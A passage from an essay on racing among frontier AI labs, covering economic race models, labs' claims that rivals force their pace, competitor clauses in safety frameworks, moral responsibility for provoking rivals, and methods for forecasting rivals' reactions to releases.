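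In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 British firms in seventeen industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argue that competition spurs closely matched firms, because innovating lets them escape it, and discourages firms that are far behind. To check that competition was the cause, they used policy changes such as privatisations and the European single market, which governments had made for reasons with little obvious link to innovation.

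Leading AI labs are close together, so on this evidence rivalry probably makes them invest more. But Aghion and colleagues compared whole industries over years, so their result doesn't show the effect of a single product launch. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) also describes the wider evidence as mixed, partly because "competition" can mean different things.

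### Models of a race to dangerous AI

In a patent race, the losers' investment is wasted. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known early model of an AI race, and it adds the possibility of disaster. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. A team that takes less care moves faster but is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits the paper with showing how the value of being first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

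Armstrong and his co-authors found that having more teams, greater enmity between them, and knowledge of one another's capabilities can each increase the danger. A team that knows it is only slightly behind also knows that taking a little less care might put it in front. This applies to releases because every rival learns from a launch how far behind it is.

A human experiment supports part of this account. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reused the game, describes its rules. Unsafe development always earned more in that round, but each unsafe choice raised the risk of losing everything at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after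 each round, so participants didn't know when it would end.

Participants chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind. Fernández Domingos and Han had also predicted a difference between levels of risk, but the data did not support it. Participants seem to have cared more about their position than about the size of the danger. However, they were playing for experimental rewards, and a disaster hurt only the player who caused it.

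*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors are more likely to race when a disaster from advanced AI could hurt everyone. Each competitor would suffer the same harm whether it moved or waited, so the harm cancels out when it compares the two, leaving only the fear that somebody else will move first. The argument is strongest if a rival would take the same risk anyway. If one competitor's restraint makes the disaster noticeably less likely, the harm no longer cancels out.

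*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of two countries to argue that self-interest could favour a moratorium. If both pause, the one with a capability lead of \(\Delta\) wins with probability

\[
P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}},
\]

where \(\sigma\) measures how uncertain the technology is. A country that races while the other pauses gets a boost of \(B = (1 - s)/\sigma\), where \(s\) is how much safety it keeps, and its chance of winning rises to \(P/(P + (1-P)e^{-B})\). Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely \(1 - W\).

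Suppose two countries are level, with \(s = 0.85\), as in the paper, and \(W = 0.4\). Racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if \(\sigma = 0.1\), but only to 57% if \(\sigma = 0.5\). If a catastrophe is worth nothing, racing against a country that pauses is worthwhile in the first case as long as it adds less than about 14 percentage points of catastrophic risk, and in the second only if it adds less than about 4. People who think the race is worth running therefore need to believe that moving faster reliably leads to winning, that losing is very bad, or that the added risk is small.

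*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a response to Amodei's call to pace the frontier, models two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily at less than that maximum, and the danger depends on how far the more capable firm's AI is above it. In one outcome, two equally capable firms both pause when they are not too far above the threshold and race when they are further above it. A release that reflected a large jump in capability could then turn pausing into racing, even if it attracted little publicity. Racing remains a possible outcome even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the labs can advance.

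This model and *Racing to the Precipice* give different results about secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back in a similar two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh. The results probably differ because competitors can use the information in different ways. In a one-time race, a team that learns it is slightly behind can only take more risks. When firms choose their speeds repeatedly, each can hold back as long as it sees the other doing so. Whether a release worsens a race by revealing a lab's progress may therefore depend on whether the labs are trying to cooperate.

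*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also divides the incentive to race into impatience for the benefits, the harm that falls on others, and the contest between labs. A rival's release most directly affects the contest. If most of the incentive comes from impatience, a lab will hurry with or without rivals, as in Richardson's model when \(g\) is large. The paper estimates the size of these parts for a modelled period of rapid AI progress, but it does not base the estimates on labs' past responses to launches.

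### Racing without a race

Models that end in a race generally assume that going fast is in each competitor's own interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, doubts that this holds for AI. Chess champions may be playing chess with great determination, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament, and their strategy is a mistake. Similarly, companies and countries may be rushing to build AI even though rushing is not clearly in their own interest.

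She compares the competitors to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. She objects to two conclusions that people draw from the word "race": that they are justified in doing great harm to others to win, and that coordination is pointless because their opponents will never stop. Both conclusions require the incentives to be those of a race. If the competitors have misjudged their interests, somebody might persuade them to stop.

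Grace's argument doesn't undermine the effect-based definition, which concerns only what rivals do. In Richardson's equations, \(k\) can be large because executives are frightened, badly advised or imitating one another. A lab that sets off a foolish rush has still sped up its competitors. Grace's distinction does weaken the labs' claim that they are forced to respond, since pressure from rivals does not by itself show that keeping up is the best choice.

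## Are labs forced to respond to rivals, as they say?

Lab leaders often say that competitors leave them little choice about how fast to go. These statements deserve attention because outsiders rarely know why a company changed its plans. But leaders also benefit from making them, so we need other evidence to judge how far a lab had to respond.

### What the leaders say

Anthropic cited its competitors' speed as one reason for loosening its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropping its pledge to pause development. Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

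OpenAI used the argument later in the year. In September it called for international standards, partly to solve "collective action problems" such as the labs' prisoner's dilemma (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). In *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that without shared standards the more careful labs would be at a competitive disadvantage. They said OpenAI was increasingly making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

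Politicians say much the same about China. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow down, arguing that China could then get ahead, and that his adviser David Sacks agreed. Amodei had given a similar reason for opposing a complete halt, although he wanted a slower pace. People who agree that rivals will not wait can therefore draw opposite conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for rules that bind every lab, while Trump opposes slowing any of them down.

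Some leaders have wanted rivals to react. When Microsoft launched its new Bing on 7 February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge, a technology news site, that he hoped Google would respond. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he said. But Google had declared its code red in December and had announced Bard the day before the launch. It was already reacting, mainly to ChatGPT, so his remark is only weak evidence that Microsoft caused the reaction he wanted.

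### Why the claim is useful, and what it can do

A lab leader who says that rivals leave no choice can tell employees who worry about safety that slowing down would only hand the lead to someone less careful. The leader can also use the argument to persuade investors to pay for more chips now and governments not to restrict one lab alone. If a hurried release later does harm, the leader can blame a rival for starting the rush.

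According to InfoCom, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. But a company that gains from saying it is under pressure may really be under pressure. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are more credible on this point than their chief executives, because they were asking the government to help slow down their own employers.

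Talk of a race can also help start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of race rhetoric, which they thought could do harm even if nobody was racing. They worried that this rhetoric would make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

The American "missile gap" is an example of a mistaken belief about a rival. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's government still went ahead with a large expansion of its own missile force.

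Official American forecasts of Soviet forces were mostly too low in the years Wohlstetter studied, so this was not the usual mistake, at least in that period. Labs can check on each other more easily than the two superpowers could, because anyone can try a competitor's released model. But they can't try an unreleased one, so it is hard to contradict a leader who says that a rival is about to pull ahead.

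### Competitor clauses

Labs have also written the argument into their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards those abilities require. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025. At least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to how much risk their models add beyond that from competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

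OpenAI added its clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It covers the case where another developer releases a model with "High or Critical" capability, OpenAI's two levels of dangerous ability, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards in that area, but only under these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
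- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

These are real restrictions, and OpenAI said the last one was meant to avoid a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism. The Decoder pointed out that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The clause may not last in this form, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

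Anthropic broadened its exception over time. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could do this because the extra risk it added would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

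Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, restructured the policy to separate what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argued that if one lab paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

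An appendix makes some promises depend on what competitors do. Several of these promises concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
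| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of the promises to delay applies when several labs are close in capability and at least one can't show that its models are safe, which is roughly how the labs describe their situation. Because the leading labs are so close, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. A single careless or secretive competitor would also release Anthropic from the promise in the second row.

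The policy does not forbid Anthropic from pausing in such a situation. In April 2026 the company clarified that it might pause in other cases too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised that July, says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. But the company named no event that would require it to pause.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, described the change as a different starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. If no company changes its plans, the strong safeguards remain only under the old policy.

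Williams and Freund at first disliked the update but became more positive on closer reading, because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and had promised regular reports on the risks of its models. They also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since this would bring expensive safeguards or a pause. They thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not follow. But they worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

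### How such a clause can lower standards

Competitor clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If terrorists can already get help from a competitor's model, strict safeguards on yours may protect few people. This reasoning is sound in some cases, but Williams and colleagues list several ways it can go wrong.

A company has to show that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own and that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Labs find it hard to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards while still unsure whether the model needed them. Competitors also keep many of their safeguards private. As a step towards a shared measure of capability, OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But the figures come from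 the company's own code and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Even a correct comparison does not show that lowering safeguards is harmless. For misuse, the argument depends on criminals knowing about the more dangerous model, being able to switch to it easily, and gaining nothing from using both. Criminals may use whichever model is most famous. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, the danger grows with the number of people using a badly protected model, so a second such model adds victims even if the first is just as bad.

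The argument is weakest when the danger is that a model escapes human control. Williams and colleagues suppose that one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, so two could double the chance. With five such models, the total would be 4.9% if the risks were independent. Each lab could truthfully say it had added only about one percentage point.

Standards can therefore slip gradually, as companies make small reductions that each look reasonable. They can also fall quickly. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, most labs are at 8, and one lab releases a dangerous model at 3. If the others may go down to just above the least careful lab, they can all drop to 4. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but only if OpenAI judges the risk correctly, and a company that wants to launch soon has a reason to underestimate it. Williams and colleagues remark that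 it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A lab that needs fewer safeguards can release a finished model earlier, so a clause of this kind would bring releases forward rather than speed up development.

### Checking a claim of compulsion

When a lab says a rival forced it to act, it is claiming that it would otherwise have acted differently. Outsiders can ask whether the lab had planned the move before the rival acted, whether other companies in the same position did the same, and whether the lab had time to build what it calls a response. OpenAI, for instance, could not have built GPT-5.2 in answer to Gemini 3, though its code red may have affected the release date.

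We can also look at what the lab gave up. A company that cancels projects or moves hundreds of people to respond probably believes it has to. If it blames a rival for something that saves it money, we should be more sceptical. We can also judge how strong the pressure is by what a lab gives up to be cautious. OpenAI said it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", and Constantin put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI accepted both, so competition had made caution harder but not impossible.

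The case that ChatGPT forced Google to respond is fairly strong on these questions. Google already had LaMDA, so ChatGPT did not force it to invent a chatbot. But Google moved staff from several departments and merged two AI labs, disruptive steps that are hard to explain as a pretence. It also had its advertising business to defend. No other company had so much to lose in search, so there is no good comparison.

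Google plausibly had to offer the public some kind of chatbot, but it is much less clear that it had to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. It could have moved just as many people to the project, kept its old review process, and launched later. When a company says it had to respond, we should ask which parts of the response it means.

Anthropic's case for dropping its pause commitment is weaker. The company had already made its safeguards conditional on competitors' in 2024, before whatever its rivals were doing in early 2026. By its own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was predicting pressure. The change also relieved Anthropic of a possible burden, because it no longer promised to protect future models against theft by governments unless others did so too. Later in 2026, Anthropic delayed training for six weeks, a decision it said it made independently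 of any security incidents, according to InfoCom. The delay was short, but it shows that the company had some room to hold back on its own.

Other labs in a similar position did not all respond the same way. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its safety protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, and in September it removed that line. It still argued that some safeguards do little good unless everyone uses them, so the difference may be mostly wording. This does not refute Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab could make the world less safe, but a company can be right about that and still exaggerate when it says it has no choice.

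### Who is responsible when a rival chooses to hurry?

If a launch does lead a rival to rush and release something dangerous, the rival is responsible for its own decision. It is harder to say whether the lab that launched first also bears some of the blame.

Someone who prompts a rival to act dangerously may or may not share the blame. If one driver challenges another to a race on a public road and the second driver kills a pedestrian, most people would blame both. If a restaurant cuts its prices and a competitor saves money by skipping fire inspections, most people would blame only the competitor. The second driver and the competitor both freely chose to do something dangerous in response to a rival. But a street race is inherently dangerous, and the challenge has no purpose except to start one. The restaurant's low prices are good for its customers, and its owner could reasonably expect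 the competitor to respond in a safer way.

AI launches have features of both. A new model may help millions of people, and its maker isn't telling anyone else to skip tests. But the lab may know that a rival will respond by cutting its safety work. After the press reported in January 2023 that Google planned faster reviews, other companies could no longer treat this as a remote possibility. A lab that foresees such a reaction and launches anyway, mainly to embarrass the rival, is closer to the driver.

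Nadella's remark is somewhere in between. He wanted Google to react, so he can't claim the reaction surprised him. But wanting a dominant company to compete harder is normal in business, and users often benefit. He would be much more open to blame if he had expected Google to launch unsafe products, and we can't tell from his remark whether he did.

The best argument against blaming the first lab is that it would give reckless companies too much power. If a lab had to hold back whenever a rival might react badly, the most reckless rival would have the most control over everyone else. It could even gain by seeming easily alarmed. A careful lab would give up useful products because of a rival's bad judgment.

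This is a good reason not to hold the first lab fully responsible for what follows, but the lab should still take the reaction into account. If it can foresee harm and easily avoid it, for example by launching with less fanfare or by not comparing itself with a rival, it should at least consider doing so. Blame, unlike months gained, also need not add up to a fixed total, so blaming the first lab for provoking a rival need not reduce the rival's own blame.

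A company that rushes a release can't excuse itself by pointing out that everyone else was rushing too. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the other owners took none. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable. Williams and colleagues also suggest that a lab that weakens its existing safeguards because of a competitor could be in a worse legal position than one that never had any, since it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

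A lab that says its rivals force it to release models also makes its own releases harder to defend. If OpenAI's releases leave Anthropic no choice, then Anthropic's releases presumably put similar pressure on OpenAI. A small company can reply that the pressure comes mostly from the market leader. Anthropic could fairly say this in early 2023, when few people had heard of Claude, but the argument became much less convincing once OpenAI had declared a code red over Claude.

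## Can a lab forecast rivals' reactions before a release?

A lab that provokes a dangerous rush is more open to blame if it could have foreseen it. Labs can make sensible guesses about which rivals will react and how, but there is much less reason to think they can predict how many months a rival will gain.

### Actual and expected effects

The gain in the earlier formula is an actual effect, because it compares what a rival did with what it would have done otherwise. A lab deciding whether to launch has to rely on the expected effect, which is the average of the possible gains, weighted by how likely a careful forecaster would have thought each one on the evidence available at the time. Suppose that before Wren's launch such a forecaster would have estimated a 2% chance of a four-month speed-up and a 98% chance of none. The expected effect was 0.08 months, or about two days, and the actual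 effect was four months. Wren's maker may therefore have made a reasonable decision even though the launch sped up the race.

The law of negligence draws a similar distinction. In 1947 contaminated spinal anaesthetics paralysed two patients at an English hospital. Staff had stored the glass ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, which apparently seeped in through invisible cracks. When the case reached the Court of Appeal in 1954, Lord Justice Denning said the court must not look at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". The court found no negligence because doctors in 1947 did not know of this danger.

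Courts ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so not having thought about the danger is no defense. A defendant who could have foreseen the kind of harm is usually liable for all of it, even if it was worse than anyone expected. By analogy, if OpenAI could have foreseen that ChatGPT would make Google cut corners, it could not excuse itself by saying that Google cut more corners than OpenAI had expected.

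Philosophers also distinguish the act that would turn out best from the act that is reasonable to choose. In an example from Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. The first will relieve it without curing it. One of the other two will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe the first drug, although it is certainly not the best of the three. Similarly, a lab can be right to delay a launch even if the launch would have alarmed nobody.

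### What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

OpenAI did not foresee how many people would use ChatGPT or how Google would react. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reports that an executive told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a free chatbot within two weeks, which confused some of them because the company had spent the year working towards GPT-4.

Some employees who knew about ChatGPT's launch started a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had launched.

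Willison (2025) quotes more recollections from early 2023. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by" ChatGPT. Forbes also reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to focus on more specialised products, then changed its mind in November. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that he and his colleagues had been surprised and were trying to catch up.

Several people gave these accounts, and the accounts fit the hurried launch, so OpenAI was probably surprised. But they show what OpenAI expected, and a careful forecaster might have expected something different. The bettors were guessing for fun, and their guesses were about users rather than rivals.

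In November 2022, image generators such as Stable Diffusion had just shown how quickly people would take up an easy-to-use AI tool, Google depended on advertising, and it already had a chatbot of its own. From these clues, a forecaster might have put the chance of an emergency at Google at perhaps 5% or 10%. A much higher figure would have been hard to defend, since no earlier chatbot had made a large company reorganise itself.

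In 2023 Amodei told Patel that his track record on predicting things like a commercial explosion in AI was "terrible", and that he didn't see anyone whose record was great. He said that scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and computing power to how well it predicts text, had been very predictable, but that the specific abilities that would emerge had not. He compared this to weather, where averages are easier to predict than a particular day.

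A lab might likewise learn, for example, that about one major launch in four makes a rival hurry, without being able to say which one will. Amodei's defence that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of 2022–23 covers only the past. By his own account of his forecasting, he could not have promised that Anthropic's next product would not cause another.

### What other industries can teach

In everyday consumer goods, companies usually don't respond when a competitor cuts its prices or advertises more. *Competitive Reactions to Advertising and Promotion Attacks* (Steenkamp, Nijs and colleagues, 2005) covered more than 400 product categories over four years and found that the most common response was none. In the 2002 working-paper version, *Competitive Reactions and the Cross-Sales Effects of Advertising and Promotion*, 53.7% of price promotions drew no price promotion in reply, and 82.5%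 of advertising attacks drew no change in advertising.

Their method is useful because it estimates a counterfactual. They had weekly data on the top three brands in each Dutch category. For each pair of brands, they forecast one brand's prices and advertising from the data up to a given week, then forecast them again assuming the other brand had unexpectedly launched a promotion or campaign. They measured the reaction as the difference between the two forecasts.

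About 30% of price promotions led a rival to promote its own brand more, while about 16% led it to promote less. In the Dutch toilet-paper market, the leading brand responded to a challenger's promotion by raising its prices slightly and, two months later, advertising more. Few reactions of any kind had lasting consequences.

Steenkamp and colleagues also found that brands retaliated more strongly with price cuts when the attacker was powerful, when the market was growing and when they lost more sales to the attack. They retaliated less strongly in markets dominated by a few brands. The AI market has powerful attackers and is growing fast, which suggests stronger reactions, but it also has only a few leading labs, which suggests weaker ones.

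The study makes it unsafe to assume that every launch provokes a reaction from competitors. People remember the launches that did, such as ChatGPT, and forget the rest. But 53.7% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that OpenAI will ignore a new Claude, because a week-long discount on toilet paper doesn't threaten a competitor's survival or show it how to make a better product, as an AI release might.

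Managers seldom try to predict how rivals will react, according to *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003). The paper analyses interviews with 101 managers about a recent price change or new product, and answers from 47 executives running imaginary companies in a business game where rivals' decisions affected their results. Across the two studies, 89% mentioned internal matters such as costs, 56% mentioned what competitors had done or were doing, and only 6% mentioned how competitors might react.

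The managers answered an open question, and some may have thought about reactions without mentioning them, so 6% is probably too low. Still, the published version, *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, reports "little incidence" of such reasoning. Asked to explain the pattern, 96 other managers mostly said that predicting reactions brought little benefit. About 81% mentioned company culture, including a short-term focus and the need to justify decisions to colleagues. Only about 2% said that competitors' choices had little effect on each other. Similarly, people at a lab's launch meeting will find it easier to persuade colleagues with benchmark scores and server costs than with a hunch about how Google will react.

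Montgomery and colleagues asked academics at research seminars to guess the managers' explanations before seeing them. Only 39% guessed correctly. The researchers asked first because people who know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. Anyone who now asks whether OpenAI should have foreseen Google's code red has the same problem, and it's hard to find a knowledgeable judge who doesn't know what happened.

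Managers may also miss reactions that have already happened. Montgomery and Clark, in *Perceiving Competitive Reactions*, had teams in a business game record when they reacted to competitors and when they thought competitors had reacted to them. The teams missed 79% of the actual reactions, according to Montgomery and colleagues. A lab that judges its forecasts by its own impression of what rivals did could therefore fail to predict a reaction and then fail to notice it.

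### Ways to make a forecast

The simplest method starts with a base rate, the share of past releases that made a rival hurry. In advertising, researchers can estimate a reaction function from past data, which shows how much one brand's spending changes when another's does. *Explaining competitive reaction effects* says that companies can use these functions to anticipate what competitors will do. But Steenkamp and colleagues, for example, had about 200 weeks of data on each category. Labs have had far fewer major launches, and conditions have changed greatly between them.

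Two of the five launches since late 2024 that were compared earlier led OpenAI to declare a code red, a rate of 40%. Even if those five were a fair sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 78%. Dramatic cases are over-represented among them, so 40% is probably too high for a typical launch. Base rates are also least useful for a new kind of product, such as ChatGPT, which had no close precedents.

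A lab can improve on the base rate by looking at how ready its rivals are. In November 2022 OpenAI could see that Google had built LaMDA and was letting outsiders try it, so Google could respond with a product quickly. Other signs include early versions that customers are testing, large chip orders, and hiring. A rival with a nearly finished model can easily launch it early, while one short of chips may be unable to speed up its training. Readiness is therefore better evidence that a rival will release early than that it will develop faster.

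Some staff could also act as a rival's executives, such as Google's. They would read a draft of the launch announcement, with only the information Google would have, and decide how to react. They would have to choose which projects to cancel and which staff to move, so they would notice what Google would give up by responding, which is easy to overlook when guessing whether it will respond. But they would still bring their own company's assumptions. OpenAI employees who thought ChatGPT was unimpressive would probably have assumed that Google's executives would agree.

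Prediction markets could combine many people's guesses. Suppose a lab opens two markets on whether a rival will launch its next model by the end of June. Bets in one count only if the lab launches in March, and bets in the other only if it waits until May. If the prices imply chances of 60% and 45%, traders think the rival is 15 percentage points more likely to launch by the end of June if the lab launches in March. But they may think the lab will launch in March only if it has heard that the rival is nearly ready. Some of the gap then reflects the reason for the launch rather than its effect. A public market would also reveal the lab's plans, and a private one would rely on the same people who guessed 100,000 users or fewer.

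Outside forecasters are less likely to share the lab's blind spots, and OpenAI consulted some about GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch's timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model would affect "acceleration risk", meaning the danger that a race would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. The forecasters predicted, among other things, that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce acceleration.

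OpenAI was right to ask forecasters to compare different launches, because a lab can control how and when it launches. It also had them predict concrete indicators, some of which people could presumably check later. But OpenAI's summary does not name the indicators or say how large the effects would be, and the direction of the predicted effects is not surprising. A lab needs to know whether a six-month wait would save a week or three months. Nobody can check the prediction about waiting, because OpenAI launched without the extra delay. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

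OpenAI also analysed GPT-4's effect on international stability, and expected the model's main international impact to be greater demand for competing products in other countries. This forecast is more useful than a general warning about racing because it specifies a cause and where to look for it.

### Turning a forecast into a decision

Suppose that, for one release, a lab's forecasters think there is a 20% chance of speeding up the leading rival by three months, a 5% chance of speeding it up by six, and a 75% chance of no effect. The expected effect is

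\[
0.20 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 6 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.9 \text{ months.}
\]

The median forecast is zero because the chance of no effect is more than half. A cautious lab might instead use the 90th percentile, which here is three months, meaning the chance of a larger speed-up is at most one in ten. The lab can reach different decisions from the same forecast, depending on which figure it uses and how large a speed-up it will accept.

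| Figure | Predicted speed-up | If the limit is two weeks | If the limit is one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | none | launch | launch |
| Expected effect | 0.9 months | hold back | launch |
| 90th percentile | 3 months | hold back | hold back |

The median is a poor choice for a lab that launches often. Suppose it makes ten releases with this forecast, and their effects are independent and add up. Each has a median effect of zero, but together they have about a 58% chance of speeding up the rival by nine months or more. In practice the effects may overlap, as they did for labs A and B, but a lab that added up the ten medians and got zero would still be badly wrong.

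The expected effect avoids this error, but it depends heavily on the rare large cases, which are the hardest to estimate. If the chance of a six-month speed-up is 10% instead of 5%, and the chance of no effect is 70%, the expected effect rises from 0.9 months to 1.2, and a lab with a one-month limit would hold back the release. An average also counts one six-month speed-up the same as two three-month ones. If a six-month speed-up would do more than twice the harm of a three-month one, because it leaves governments no time to respond, the lab should give it extra weight.

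A fixed limit also ignores the value of the release and what the lab could do instead. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose waiting six weeks would cut the chance of a three-month speed-up to 10% and that of a six-month speed-up to 2%. The expected speed-up would fall by about two weeks, to 0.42 months. By Hand's test, the lab should wait if avoiding those two weeks of speed-up is worth more to the world than having the release during the six-week delay.

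The lab would lose sales by delaying the release, while most of the benefit would go to other people, so it has a reason to underestimate the danger. An outside panel should make the forecast, and the lab should choose its limit before it sees the result.

### Checking the forecasts later

A common way to score a forecast is to take the probability given to each outcome, subtract one if the outcome occurred or zero if it didn't, square the result, and add up the squares. Lower scores are better. The forecast above scores 0.105 if there is no speed-up, 1.205 if the speed-up is three months, and 1.505 if it is six. A forecast that gave no speed-up a 100% probability would score zero in the first case and 2 in the others.

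The overconfident forecaster will therefore score better than the careful one on about three releases in four. But if the careful forecaster's probabilities are right, that forecaster will have the better average over many releases, about 0.40 against 0.50. A lab that judged forecasters after a few launches that drew no reaction from rivals would keep the overconfident one.

Scoring a forecast also requires knowing the outcome, and nobody observes how much a release sped up a rival. Forecasters can instead predict events that outsiders can check, such as whether Google will release a model with an ECI above some level by a given date. But getting these right doesn't show that they can predict how much a rival's launch speeds Google up.

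Labs could adapt Steenkamp and colleagues' approach. Before anyone outside knows about a release, forecasters would write down when they expect each rival to reach its next level of capability. The lab would later compare those dates with the actual ones. For a single release, the gap is weak evidence of the release's effect, because the forecast itself may be wrong. Averaging over many releases should partly cancel the forecasting errors, leaving an estimate of the average speed-up.

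A lab may need too many releases to measure reliably how much it speeds up a rival. Suppose forecasts of the rival's release dates are typically off by three months, some early and some late. The lab would need about 44 releases for an average speed-up of 0.9 months to be twice its standard error. By then, the labs, their products and their training methods may have changed so much that the average no longer applies.

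Rivals' own records would give better evidence. Because each team recorded its own reactions, Montgomery and Clark could tell which ones the teams had missed. Labs could similarly give their development schedules to an independent auditor, who would note any changes after a competitor's launch and publish them once they were commercially harmless. Labs have reasons to refuse, but they would be disclosing dates rather than methods.

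### Simpler stand-ins

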